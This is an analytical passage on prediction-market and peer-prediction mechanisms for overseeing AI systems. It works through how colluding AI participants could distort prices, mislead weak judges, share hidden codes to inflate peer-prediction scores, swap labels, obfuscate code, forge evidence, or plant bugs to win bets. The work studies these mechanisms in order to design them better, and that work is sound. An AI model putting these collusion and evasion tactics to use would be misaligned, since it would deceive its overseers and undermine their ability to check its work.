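Collusion among all the traders need not distort a logarithmic market settled by an outside fact, however. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, as Chen and Vaughan put it, so if a coalition includes all the traders, the payments between them cancel. The coalition is then in the same position as a single trader who moves the price once, and it does best on average by setting the price to the probability it believes. If its members care only about their winnings, they should pool everything they know and report the result.

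Cooperation can even make the price more accurate. In the earlier example, two AI systems each knew half of what decided whether a program was safe, so neither had a reason to move the price from 98 percent. If they share what they know, they can settle the question and together earn an average of $9.80 at b = 100.

The operator sees only the experts' pooled estimate, not how they disagree. Separate reports would show the disagreement, but paying for each report separately rewards the experts for hiding it.

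The result also depends on the order of trading. Chun and Shachter prove that arbitrage becomes possible again if an outsider trades just before each member of the coalition and the outsiders ignore what the coalition does. Each member's pay is then a score minus an amount that the coalition can't affect, which is like paying the members separately. With beliefs of 40, 50 and 90 percent and b at 100, they would again gain about 40 dollars by all moving the price to 64.5 percent. The operator's loss would still be limited, so the outsiders would bear the cost. Chun and Shachter call these conditions "rather strong", and outsiders who learn from the price wouldn't meet them.

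The traders must also have no control over the fact that settles the market. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) studies two traders, Alice and Bob, whose own votes decide the outcome. If Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice stops trying to predict the vote. She moves the price partway and leaves Bob the rest of the market maker's money. In one example with the quadratic rule, she does this whenever Bob's chance of trading is above about 5 percent. AI systems that bet on whether a program will pass its tests could do the same if they can also edit the program. If a judge decides what the bets pay, a coalition could also try to manipulate the judge.

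### When the coalition wants a false price

*SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, uses a general definition under which a scheme resists collusion if no coalition up to a stated size can raise its expected total gain by more than a stated amount. *SoK* stresses that any such guarantee depends on what the participants are assumed to value. The results above assume that they value only the payments, which is false for a coalition with a stake in the verdict.

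Suppose a group of AI systems wrote a program and will benefit if it ships. Together they believe there is an 80 percent chance that it has a serious flaw, and nobody else knows anything about it. A logarithmic market on whether there is a flaw opens at 0.5, with b at 100. If the group moves the price to 0.8, it earns an average of about 19 dollars, the same as a single trader with that belief. If it doesn't trade, it gives up that money. If it moves the price to 0.2, it loses an average of about 64 dollars, which leaves it about 83 dollars worse off than if it had traded honestly.

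In general, let the coalition believe f and leave the price at r. Subtracting its expected winnings at r from those at f gives the same formula as for Alice's loss from exaggerating in the market that Chen and colleagues studied:

cost = b [f ln(f/r) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − r))].

The formula no longer depends on the starting price, and it applies to a whole coalition because payments between members cancel. The expression in brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

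If the coalition would gain V dollars from leaving the price at r, honesty is more profitable only if leaving it there costs the coalition more than V, so b must be greater than V divided by the relative entropy. The table applies this to a V of 1,000 dollars. The last column is b ln 2, the most the operator can lose when the price starts at 0.5.

| Price the coalition leaves | Cost at b = 100 | b needed to outweigh $1,000 | Operator's maximum loss |
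|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $2.57 | 38,900 | $26,900 |
| 0.5 (silence) | $19.27 | 5,190 | $3,600 |
| 0.2 | $83.18 | 1,200 | $830 |

For any given false price, the required subsidy grows in proportion to the stake, so a stake of a million dollars multiplies the last two columns by a thousand. Extreme lies need the smallest subsidy to deter, because the coalition loses more of its own money on them, and small lies need the largest. If the operator blocks the program only when the price is above 0.7, the coalition can lower the price to 0.7 and stop there, which costs it $2.57 at b = 100.

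A decision that changes gradually with the price would reduce the reward for stopping just short of a threshold. Suppose the coalition gains 50 cents for every point the price falls, or 50 dollars for a fall from 1 to 0. With b at 100 and a belief of 0.8, the coalition's most profitable price is about 0.69. Doubling b raises it to about 0.75. A larger subsidy reduces the distortion in this case, but no finite subsidy removes it.

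If a coalition benefits from staying silent, paying it to tell the truth always costs at least as much as its silence is worth to it. In a market that opens at 0.5, an honest coalition can earn at most b ln 2, even if it is certain of the answer. So if silence is worth a million dollars to the coalition, the operator must be prepared to lose at least a million to make honesty more profitable.

The operator can shift some of this cost to the coalition by opening the market at a price that implies a higher probability of a flaw. If the market opens at 0.9, a coalition that wants a price of 0.5 has to trade to move it there, and loses an average of about 15 dollars at b = 100. An honest report would have earned it an average of about 4 dollars. The difference is still 19 dollars, because the opening price doesn't affect the cost of a lie, but the operator now pays an average of 4 dollars for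 an honest report instead of 19. However, the operator's maximum loss rises from 69 dollars to 230, which it would pay if the traders proved that there was no flaw.

All of this requires a limit on what the coalition could gain. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) addresses the same problem in markets settled by reports from people who may have bet on them. Its payments for truthful reporting must exceed what a person could win by reporting falsely, so its guarantee assumes a cap on how much each person can spend in the market. An AI developer can similarly limit how much depends on any one market's price. It can also measure the stake directly when the stake is a reward it hands out, such as points for code that ships.

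## Who settles the bets when the judge knows less than the traders

A coalition that leaves a false price in a logarithmic market loses money because an outside fact eventually shows that the price was wrong. Hanson and Oprea's argument also depends on such a fact, since without it a manipulator's money would not pass to better-informed traders. But few questions in AI oversight can be settled by such a fact in time.

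Views on market-based oversight first diverge over what happens when the judge knows less than the traders. People who favor markets among AI systems expect rivals to expose any lie to whoever settles the bets, while people who worry about collusion expect the participants to agree on a lie and let it stand. The outcome depends largely on what the operator uses to settle the bets in place of the fact itself.

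### A judge's final opinion

Under Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's marginal value mechanism, the copies' rewards add up to how much the judge's final decision improves on the first, minus costs. That improvement is only the judge's estimate, based on what the copies chose to reveal, rather than an outside fact. A coalition therefore earns the most by telling whatever story makes the improvement look largest to a judge who has heard nothing else.

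Suppose the decision is which probability to state, the logarithmic rule scores it, and information costs nothing. If the judge starts at p₀ and ends at p, the total is

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

This is again relative entropy, which grows as the judge's opinion moves away from where it started, in either direction. So even a coalition with no stake in the verdict earns more by moving the judge further. One example is the earlier seller whose claim moves a judge from 0.1 to 0.4, and who also holds context that would bring the judge back to 0.2.

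| What the copies reveal | Judge's final opinion | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0 |
| The claim and the context | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| The claim alone | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| A more dramatic story, if they have one | 0.9 | 1.76 |

Copies that act separately reach the outcome in the second row, because any of them can earn 0.09 by adding the context. A coalition prefers the third row. The copy that stays silent gives up 0.09, but its silence raises the first copy's reward from −0.05 to 0.31, so together they gain 0.27, which they can share.

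Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh saw this danger and proposed always letting one more copy join. This can work because each newcomer could earn 0.09 by supplying the context, so it will want at least that much to keep quiet. The first copy can pay off two newcomers and keep 0.13, more than the 0.04 it would earn by telling everything. A third payment would leave it with slightly less than 0.04, so if newcomers keep arriving, honesty becomes the better choice.

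The remedy assumes that each newcomer cares about its own reward and must be separately rewarded for staying silent. Copies of one model may stay silent without that reward, however many are added, if they all reason alike and conclude that silence is best for the group. The remedy also requires the newcomer to know what the others are withholding. Identical copies meet this requirement, but different models don't if only the one that wrote the program knows about the context. That model can then tell its half-truth without colluding with the others.

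A careful judge has some defense against a lone seller. In the example, the context is favorable two times in three when the claim is true, and seeing favorable context would raise the judge's probability from 0.4 to 0.5. A seller with favorable context would show it. If the judge knows that the seller has seen the context, silence means that the context is unfavorable, and the judge should lower the probability to 0.2. But a judge who knows less than the traders often can't tell what they have looked at. If sellers have seen the context only half the time, a silent seller may not have seen it, so the judge should settle on 0.35 and the half-truth still works fairly well.

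### What a true claim costs to defend

The opposite failure is that a true and useful claim never gets made. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example that is easiest to follow as a decision about whether to ship a program. At first, shipping looks better than holding the program back by 1 unit. Three pieces of information would each reverse the judge's view:

- The code has a flaw, so holding it back looks better by 1.
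- Users apparently can't reach the flawed part, so shipping looks better by 1.
- A full trace shows that they can reach it, so holding it back looks better by 1, and this is the right decision.

Reporting the flaw and rebutting the report both cost almost nothing. If one copy reports the flaw, another will rebut it and collect 1, leaving the first with a reward of −1. Producing the trace would earn 1 but cost 100, so no copy does it. The first copy predicts this and doesn't report the flaw, so the program ships.

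The result would change if a wrong decision cost 1,000 instead of 1, because a copy could then earn 900 by producing the trace. The copy that would otherwise rebut the report would expect this and stay silent, so the first copy could report the flaw safely and nobody would have to pay for the trace. In this example, the judge can therefore lose at most about what the defense costs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a similar limit for the mechanism in general, but have not done so.

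Even if they succeed, the limit will be weaker the more defense costs, and an informed participant may be able to raise that cost. For example, a model that writes a program can make the code so tangled that tracing a flaw costs 10,000, and flaws that would do 9,000 in damage then go unreported.

Collusion would help in this example. Copies that agreed not to rebut the report would earn a total of 1, and the judge would decide correctly. But they would make the same agreement if the report were false, so the judge learns nothing from the absence of a rebuttal.

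### The last participant's report

In the self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues, the last report plays the part of the fact. A "yes" contract pays whatever probability the last participant states. If that probability is r, someone who moved the price from q′ to q receives

b [r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))].

The last k participants receive a flat fee instead of a score. If the operator wants to score 20 participants on average and k is 5, the market should have a 1/25, or 4 percent, chance of ending after each report. Each participant then has an 82 percent chance of being scored and an 18 percent chance of receiving the fee.

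The fee addresses the temptation to exaggerate. At b = 100, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns about 2 dollars if the last participant also reports 0.6, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 earns about 37 dollars if the last participant also reports 0.9. A participant who can influence the last report therefore has an incentive to push it toward certainty. Keeping at least k reports between the two participants lets independent evidence outweigh that influence.

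The number of reports needed depends on how good everyone's evidence is. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between what a participant believes and what it expects the last participant to say. The bound guarantees a gap below one percentage point once there are 21 later participants if everyone's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, or 149 if it is right 60 percent of the time. If one participant's evidence is right 99 percent of the time and everyone else's 60, the number is 383. Fewer may be enough in practice. Operators want much better-informed participants, but having one makes this kind of settlement harder.

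Suppose a coalition makes the last report. Given all the evidence, the chance that a program is safe is 0.2. An early colluder moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9, and an honest participant then moves it down to 0.2. If both report early enough to be scored, their payments at b = 100 depend on who reports last.

| Last report | Early colluder | Honest participant |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.2 | −$117 | +$136 |
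| Colluding, 0.9 | +$37 | −$115 |

The last colluder collects the same fee whatever it reports, so this lie costs it nothing. If an outside fact settled the bets, moving the price from 0.2 to 0.9 would cost it 136 dollars on average. The scheme can fail all three tests here: the price is wrong, the operator pays for it, and the honest participant loses 115 dollars because it reported correctly.

Random stopping gives some protection because the coalition doesn't know which report will be last. With the numbers above, a false report has a 4 percent chance of being last and an 82 percent chance of being scored against a later, possibly honest, report. If later participants would correct the price to 0.2, each false report costs the coalition about 111 dollars on average, and lying pays only if the verdict is worth more than about 2,800 dollars to the coalition.

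This protection disappears if the coalition can predict when the market will end, or if it makes up most of the participants. If every participant belongs to the coalition, the first can report near certainty and the rest can agree. Together they collect almost b ln 2, or 69 dollars, regardless of the truth. If an outside fact settled the market, the same coalition would do best by reporting what it believed.

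Srinivasan and colleagues mention two other designs that might help. One runs separate markets on the same question and scores each against the other, so participants can't influence the report that settles their pay, but copies of one model could still tell the same lie in both markets. The other puts trusted participants in the last k places. For an operator overseeing a strong model, those participants would probably be weaker models, which, much like the judge, have little to go on except the reports they are supposed to check.

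There is little practical evidence either way. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on scientific replications that predicted 75 percent of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders based on the final prices instead. But the traders had expected to be paid based on the results, so the market's success doesn't show how people trade when they know that only the price matters. The review compares a market where traders know this to a bubble with no fundamental value.

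### Evidence that participants submit

An operator can check reports only against each other, but can inspect evidence itself. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses this to settle questions such as which of two AI models is better at a task. Traders bet on the answer and also submit evidence, in this case test questions with their correct answers. The market closes once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence.

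The operator then finds the share of the evidence that supports each model, θ_A and θ_B, and draws the winner at random. The better-supported model has the better chance, which for two models is

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how closely the draw follows the evidence. At a low temperature, the draw nearly always picks the better-supported model, and at a high one it is close to a coin toss.

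Traders also earn money for submitting evidence. The market uses the logarithmic rule, but b falls as good evidence comes in, so a trader whose evidence lowers b gains even without changing the price. The gain is largest when the market is most uncertain. Cautious participants can therefore earn something without risking a loss.

If an outside fact settles the market, traders do best by submitting all their evidence. If the evidence itself settles it, a trader might want to withhold whatever hurts their bet. Hossain and colleagues prove that by withholding evidence, a trader who holds a share w of the K pieces can change the candidates' chances of winning by at most w/τ in total, where τ is the temperature. The operator can therefore make the gain from withholding as small as they like by raising the temperature.

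The result covers a single trader, who may withhold evidence but not forge it. The operator has to set the temperature according to how much evidence the largest holder has, and a coalition can hold much more than any one member appears to. Suppose K is 100 and ten traders each supply 4 pieces of evidence. To limit each trader's influence to 0.05, the operator sets the temperature at 0.8. If the ten are colluding, they supply 40 percent of the evidence, and the limit on their joint influence at that temperature is 0.5.

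Suppose B is better, and 60 percent of all test questions favor it. If every trader were honest, they would submit 60 questions that favor B and 40 that favor A. Instead, the coalition submits 40 genuine questions that all favor A. Honest traders submit the other 60, of which 24 favor A, so the final count is 64 to 36 for A. The table shows how this changes the draw. It also shows what the coalition earns on average if b stays at 100 and the coalition first bets on A at the price that honest evidence would justify.

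| Temperature | B's chance if all are honest | B's chance with the coalition | Coalition's profit on its bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 6% | $179 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 41% | $4 |
| 8 | 51% | 49% | less than 5¢ |

A temperature of 8 would lower the limit for the whole coalition to 0.05, but the draw would then hardly depend on the evidence. Hossain and colleagues reply that the operator can ignore the draw and look at the count, which is reliable as long as traders submit all their evidence. That works when the traders care only about their bets. The count in this example is 64 to 36 for the wrong model at every temperature, so a coalition that wants A to look better succeeds. It also doesn't earn less for each piece of evidence, because the quality measure Hossain and colleagues suggest scores a question that only A can answer as highly as one that only B can.

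The coalition needs about 100 test questions to find 40 that favor A. In the model, traders already have their evidence, but a language model could write all 100 questions in minutes.

Because participants can forge evidence, the operator has to rely on the judge again. A participant might submit a question with a wrong answer, or submit the same question again in different words. Hossain and colleagues explain why other traders can't be trusted to catch this. Traders who have already bet will approve only evidence that helps their bet, and traders who plan to bet later will reject all evidence, because good evidence lowers b and therefore how much they can win.

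They propose that a strong language model should decide whether to accept each piece of evidence. Anyone who disagrees can put down a deposit and argue against the decision. The model then decides again, and challengers who fail to persuade it lose their deposits. This gives outsiders a reason to report forgeries, provided they can recognize them and persuade the model. The researchers accept that the language model "remains a centralized point of failure" but expect it to make fewer mistakes as such models improve. However, the participants submitting the evidence will probably improve too.

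### Other models' answers

Peer prediction scores participants by how their answers relate to one another, with no judge deciding which are true. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. In each round a third model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer twice, the second time after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

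ln P(the target's answer, given this one) − ln P(the target's answer).

If reading the answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 10 to 40 percent, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help the expert predict what others will say about it, including their mistakes, while a misleading answer makes the expert's predictions worse. The expert needs only to predict text, not to know who is right.

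The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The scores came from an expert model with only 135 million parameters, and the process never used the correct answers. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, more than it did when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly.

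Researchers also tested whether peer prediction scores could tell honest models from deceptive ones. Language models acting as ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to work better as the gap widened. The researchers attribute this to a weak expert's heavy reliance on what it reads. Because it can't work out the answer alone, a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

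This is the best experimental evidence that a much weaker overseer can get something useful from stronger models, but the results are uneven. Across 36 pairings of an expert with a participant model, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44 to 81 percent of questions. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), barely in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Judging whether a research plan is safe may not be enough like mathematics for the strong correlation to carry over.

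Coordination among participants is the main gap. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a participant's best strategy if the others are honest, but they list collusion as an open problem. In one test, they told one, two or three participants in groups of four to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, of 0.36 billion parameters, honest participants still scored better when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four deceived. In all these groups, a single participant would have scored better with the smaller expert by being honest.

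These deceivers had instructions to mislead, but they weren't working together to raise their scores. A coalition could do much more. Suppose two models each add the same six-digit number to their answers, calculated from the question using a rule hidden from the expert. Before reading either answer, the expert assigns the number a probability of about one in a million. After reading one, it can predict the number in the other almost perfectly. That alone can add as much as ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, to each model's score, whether or not the answers are true. The proofs don't cover this trick because they allow a dishonest participant to alter its own answer but not to use a secret shared with another.

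Scores of this kind cannot penalize some forms of collusion. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) examines a large class of mechanisms that compare answers without prior information about how common each answer should be. It proves that truth-telling never scores strictly higher than an agreement to swap the labels. If every participant says "safe" when it means "unsafe" and the reverse, the answers are related to one another exactly as before. The scores are therefore the same, and determining which label is which requires information from outside the group.

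### Checking a few questions at random

The operator could often find the truth, but only at great expense. For example, a team of experts might need a week to establish whether a program has a security hole. In such cases, the operator can check a random sample of the questions and pay nothing on bets about the rest.

If a model believes a program has a 0.8 chance of being safe, reporting 0.9 instead lowers its average payment under the quadratic rule by 0.02. If the operator checks only 5 percent of questions, that average loss falls to 0.001. Multiplying the payments on checked questions by 20 restores the loss to 0.02. An honest report then earns 18.4 if a check finds the program safe, −5.6 if a check finds it unsafe, and nothing the other 95 percent of the time.

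The same adjustment works for a logarithmic market. If the operator raises b from 100 to 2,000, it can lose up to 1,386 dollars on a question it checks, but still no more than 69 dollars per question on average across checked and unchecked questions. It needs 50 expert investigations for a thousand questions, instead of one for each.

This settlement has a real advantage over the others, because the coalition again faces a fact that it can't choose. In a single market, the average cost of leaving a false price is the same as if the operator checked every question. But several conditions have to hold:

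- Participants must commit to their answers before the draw, with no way to predict it. A model that recognizes the questions an operator can afford to check will be honest on those and free to lie on the rest.
- Every question must have some chance of a check, including the hardest ones. If the operator draws only from questions that experts can answer, participants have no reason to be honest about the others.
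- The checks have to find the truth. If the experts miss the same flaws as a judge would, the payments reward participants for predicting the experts' mistakes.
- Participants must be able to bear large losses, and must care about average winnings. A lie worth 1,000 dollars needs a penalty of more than 20,000 if the liar keeps its gain even when caught. If the most it can lose is 5,000, lying pays.

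An operator can easily impose large penalties through training scores, but rare checks slow learning. When the operator checks every question, a model needs about 100 questions before the average gain from correctly moving a price from 0.50 to 0.60 is as large as the typical effect of luck. If the operator checks only 5 percent of questions and multiplies the scores by 20, the model needs about 2,000. A penalty that deters lying over thousands of questions also may not deter a model that needs only one lie to go undetected, since checking 5 percent of questions misses a single disastrous lie 19 times in 20.

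Using peer prediction on the questions that nobody checks can make things worse. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that, for every general peer prediction mechanism that its authors knew of, under fairly natural conditions, the combined scheme needs at least as many checks as a simpler one that ignores other participants' answers. Rewarding agreement lets participants gain by all giving the same effortless answer, and the checks then have to outweigh that gain. The comparison requires that honesty in the combined scheme be an equilibrium and also leave everyone at least as well off as effortless agreement does, which is the right standard if participants can coordinate. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) restates the result and notes that if effort is no burden to participants, any rate of checking above zero makes full effort an equilibrium. The rate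 an operator needs therefore depends on how much work an honest answer takes, as well as on what participants could gain from a false one.

Some checks require the operator to act, such as running a program to learn what it would do in use. Hudson recounts an earlier result that a decision maker can get honest forecasts about every option by giving each some chance of being chosen. But people often can't commit to choosing a terrible option at random, and if the chance is tiny, training a model this way takes an enormous amount of data. Hudson proves that with two or more competing predictors, the decision maker can exclude the terrible options from the random choice and still get honest forecasts for the rest.

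### When traders can change the outcome

Even a fact that anyone can observe is a poor basis for settlement if the traders can change it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* describes a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, whose own votes decide the outcome. Each has private information about a candidate and will vote yes or no. A contract pays 1 dollar if both vote yes, 50 cents if they split and nothing if both vote no. Alice trades first, from a starting price of 50 cents, and Bob may trade after her.

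If Alice raises the price, she will vote yes to protect her bet. Under the logarithmic rule, Bob then has two good options. He can push the price to 1 and vote yes too, or push it back to 0.5 and vote no. The first earns him more if Alice left the price below 0.8, and the two earn him the same at 0.8. So if she expects him to trade, she stops at 0.8. At b = 100, she makes 47 dollars and Bob makes 22, for a total of 69, the most the operator can lose. Under the quadratic rule, she stops at 0.75. Alice and Bob can do this without communicating or making an agreement.

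The final price predicts the vote perfectly, so the market would score well on a simple measure of accuracy. But Bob's vote no longer depends on what he knows about the candidate, and Alice's price shows only which way she thought his information pointed. The market works better if Bob is very unlikely to trade, because he then votes honestly and Alice has to forecast his vote. Her forecast usually reveals her own information.

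An AI system that can edit the program it bets on is in a stronger position than Alice, because it can bet on failure and then add a bug. The more the operator pays for accurate forecasts, the more the system can gain by doing this.

Participants' forecasts can also change outcomes if someone acts on them. Hudson gives an example with two options, one with a 50 percent chance of success and one with a 25 percent chance. Under the logarithmic rule with b at 1, an honest predictor expects a score of −0.69, because the decision maker will choose the first option. If the predictor claims that the first option has only a 20 percent chance, the decision maker chooses the second. That option's result is easier to predict, so the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

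Hudson proposes rewarding each of two predictors with its own score minus the other's, and using the more favorable forecast for each option. A lie about the first option then fails, because that option is still chosen on the strength of the honest predictor's 50 percent forecast. The liar also expects to score 0.22 less than its rival. Neither predictor gains from making the result more predictable, since that raises both scores equally. In small simulations with eight options, models trained this way became more accurate about all of them, while models trained without this method became better at predicting whichever option they had steered the decision toward and worse at predicting the rest.

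Because the two predictors' payments add up to zero, they lose nothing by agreeing on a lie. Their only incentive to tell the truth is the 0.22 that either could gain by breaking the agreement.

The remedy also stops working if a predictor can secretly change the outcome. Suppose both predictors think a program has an 80 percent chance of passing its tests, and then one adds a bug that makes failure certain. That predictor now predicts failure while its rival still predicts an 80 percent chance of passing, so it wins −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Hudson's proofs exclude this case because they assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. Competition between predictors therefore doesn't protect an operator who lets them bet on programs they can still edit.

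## Whether informed participants reveal what they know, and when

Even if settlement is reliable and no participants collude, a single well-informed participant can keep the price from reflecting what it knows. It can reveal its information slowly, wait for others to trade first, or mislead them and profit from correcting the mistake. Its gain depends on how the scheme pays for revised predictions and how its information combines with everyone else's.

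### Paying for each change of mind

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace imagines hiring an adviser who knows most of the evidence on a yes-or-no question but may show only part of it. The employer can check that each piece of evidence is real, but not that the adviser has shown all of it. Grace proposes paying the adviser every time the employer's answer changes within a set period. When the period ends, the answer should be the one that all the evidence supports, because otherwise the adviser could have earned another payment by showing the rest.

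The employer could cheat by listening but never admitting to a change of mind. Grace's solution is for the employer to commit to acting on the current answer, or betting on it, if the period ends without further evidence.

An employer that pays an adviser for each change to its decision can overpay, because the adviser can reveal facts in an order that causes more changes. Suppose three facts favor shipping a program and four equally strong facts favor holding it back, and the employer will hold it back unless the facts shown so far favor shipping. An adviser who presents all seven together earns nothing, because the decision doesn't change. One who alternates between the two sides, starting with a fact that favors shipping, changes the decision six times. The employer makes the right decision in both cases, but in the second it pays for six changes that leave its original decision in place.

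According to *AI safety via market making*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate, eventually rejected Grace's idea because a liar who plans ahead would split its information into ever smaller pieces to collect more money.

Hubinger's scheme rewards Adv for the size of each change in M's prediction, not the number of changes. That helps when all the evidence points the same way, since moving a prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 gives Adv a total reward of 0.3 whether it takes one step or three. But evidence usually points both ways. A commenter on Hubinger's post gave the example of a human who wants to know how many of N coins landed heads but can inspect only one at a time. The human counts every unseen coin as half a head.

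Each coin that somebody reveals moves the human's estimate by half a head, up or down. Revealing 100 coins one at a time therefore moves the estimate by a total of 50 heads. Revealing them all at once moves it from 50 to the true number, which is about 4 away on average. Someone paid for the movement would earn about twelve times as much by revealing the coins one at a time. In general, with N coins, revealing them one at a time earns N/2 and revealing them all at once earns about 0.4√N, so the advantage grows with the number of coins.

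Hubinger's M has access to all the coins and predicts the human's final estimate. But if there are far more coins than rounds, M can't predict which ones Adv will pick, so its prediction moves by nearly half a head each round and never settles.

Market scoring rules and the marginal value mechanism of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh don't have this problem, because their intermediate payments cancel. Hubinger kept the payment for movement and restricted the participants instead.

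### Looking only one step ahead

Hubinger requires both models, M and Adv, to be myopic at every step. Adv should then immediately reveal everything that pushes M in Adv's chosen direction, since it doesn't optimize for later rewards.

Other oversight proposals also need some kind of myopia, such as debaters not sacrificing one debate to do better in future ones. Hubinger thinks that myopia at each step, though stricter, is easier to verify than myopia within a debate, because the overseer only has to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all, not how far ahead it plans.

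The check for whether the models plan ahead has two parts. The training method should reward each move only for its immediate result, so that nothing pushes the models toward longer plans. They might still plan ahead, so the overseer also inspects their internal workings and adds a penalty to the loss of any model that seems to do so. M, the model that learns to predict what the human would conclude, helps with the inspection and in theory gets better at it as its predictions improve. Hubinger conceded that whether such checks would work was "still pretty unknown."

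The commenter doubted that myopia would be enough, and suggested that even an Adv that looks only one step ahead might sometimes say nothing. The smallest version of the coin example supports this. In it, there is one coin, which landed heads, and one round in which Adv can reveal it or stay silent.

- If M expects Adv to reveal the coin, it predicts 1. Revealing the coin then earns Adv nothing, but silence earns 0.5, because M has to lower its prediction to 0.5.
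- If M expects silence, it predicts 0.5, and revealing the coin earns Adv 0.5.

In the only stable outcome, Adv reveals the coin half the time and M predicts 0.75. M can see that the coin is heads, yet its prediction is only halfway between 0.5, which it would give if it knew nothing, and the correct answer of 1. Extra rounds help because M then expects Adv to reveal the coin eventually. M's first prediction rises to 0.875 with two rounds and about 0.98 with five. So a myopic Adv does little harm when rounds far outnumber the facts to reveal, but a supervisor with a hard question is more likely to have far more facts than rounds.

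Hubinger replied that an Adv that considers how its own habits have shaped M's predictions isn't myopic in the intended sense. That reply doesn't help with the single coin, because there Adv takes M's prediction as given and makes whichever move will surprise M more. The commenter guessed that training on the coin example would fail to reach the truth even with unlimited data.

### When it pays to speak first

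In a logarithmic market settled by an outside fact, a patient trader can gain from delay only if somebody else trades in the meantime. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) works out when delay is profitable, combining results from two teams, including a 2008 paper by Dimitrov and Sami. In its model, traders care only about average winnings, start from the same beliefs, and know what kind of information the others have but not its content.

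Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each run a separate test on a program that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each test is right 80 percent of the time, and b is 100. Whoever trades first moves the price to 0.8 or 0.2 and earns an average of $19.27. The other then moves the price to reflect both results and earns an average of $12.65. The two test results are substitutes, since each is worth less once the other is known, and both systems would rather go first.

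Now suppose that Alice and Bob each wrote half of a program, which works only if both halves use the same data format. Each half independently has a 60 percent chance of using format A and otherwise uses format B, and each system knows only its own half. The price starts at 0.52, the chance that the program works. If Alice trades first, she can move it only to 0.6 or 0.4, which earns her an average of $1.93. Bob can then infer her format from her trade, so he knows whether the program works. He moves the price to 1 or 0 and earns an average of $67.30. The two facts are complements, meaning that they are worth much more together than separately.

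The table adds two other cases. In one, Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and hold the same test result. In the other, a program fails only if two modules are both flawed. Each module has a 50% chance of being flawed, and each system has inspected one module.

| What Alice and Bob know | First trader earns | Second trader earns | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same test result | $19.27 | $0 | 2.00 |
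| Separate tests of one program | $19.27 | $12.65 | 1.21 |
| Two flaws that do harm only together | $21.58 | $34.66 | 0.77 |
| Two formats that have to match | $1.93 | $67.30 | 0.06 |

The last column shows what Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues call the complementarity coefficient. It is the sum of what each trader could earn by going first, divided by what they earn together when both trade honestly in turn. A value above 1 means substitutes, and one below 1 means complements.

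Honest trading at the first opportunity is provably an equilibrium whenever the traders' information is independent given the true answer, as it is for separate tests of one program. Apart from degenerate cases, no other equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades. Alice, who trades first, and Bob together earn a fixed total for bringing the price to its fully informed value. Bob's share is larger the harder his test result is to predict after Alice's trade. Alice reveals the most about Bob's result by trading honestly, which minimizes his share and maximizes hers.

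Alice would lose money by bluffing here. If her test was favorable and she moved the price down to 0.2 to fool Bob, she would lose an average of about 64 dollars on that trade. Even if Bob believed her completely, she would win back only about 56 dollars by correcting the price afterward.

### When it pays to wait or bluff

The result reverses when the traders' pieces of information are independent of each other and jointly determine the answer, as with the two formats or the votes in an election. If each trader has one turn and Alice can choose the order, she now lets Bob go first. If she can trade both before and after him, trading honestly at the first opportunity is no longer an equilibrium.

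Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues work out a bluffing equilibrium for two coins, a case that matches the program that fails only if both modules have a flaw. The contract pays if the program fails, and its price starts at 0.25. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. In her first trade, Alice can either be honest or act as though she has found a flaw.

Suppose Alice's module is sound, so she knows the program won't fail. She can move the price to 0 and earn about $28.80, or bluff by raising it to 0.5, as she would if she had found a flaw, and lose about $40.50. If Bob has found a flaw in his module, he then raises the price to 0.75, and Alice earns about $138.60 by moving it to 0. If Bob's module is sound, he moves the price to 0 himself, and Alice earns nothing more. The two cases are equally likely, so her second trade earns an average of $69.30. After subtracting the $40.50 loss, she earns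 an average of $28.80 by bluffing, the same as by trading honestly.

In equilibrium, Alice bluffs a third of the time when her module is sound. Bob knows this, so he stops at 0.75 even when Alice was honest and the program is certain to fail. The final price is still correct, because Alice has no reason to mislead anyone with the last trade. But an operator who reads the price after Bob's trade will see 0.75 in some cases where failure is certain and in others where it is impossible.

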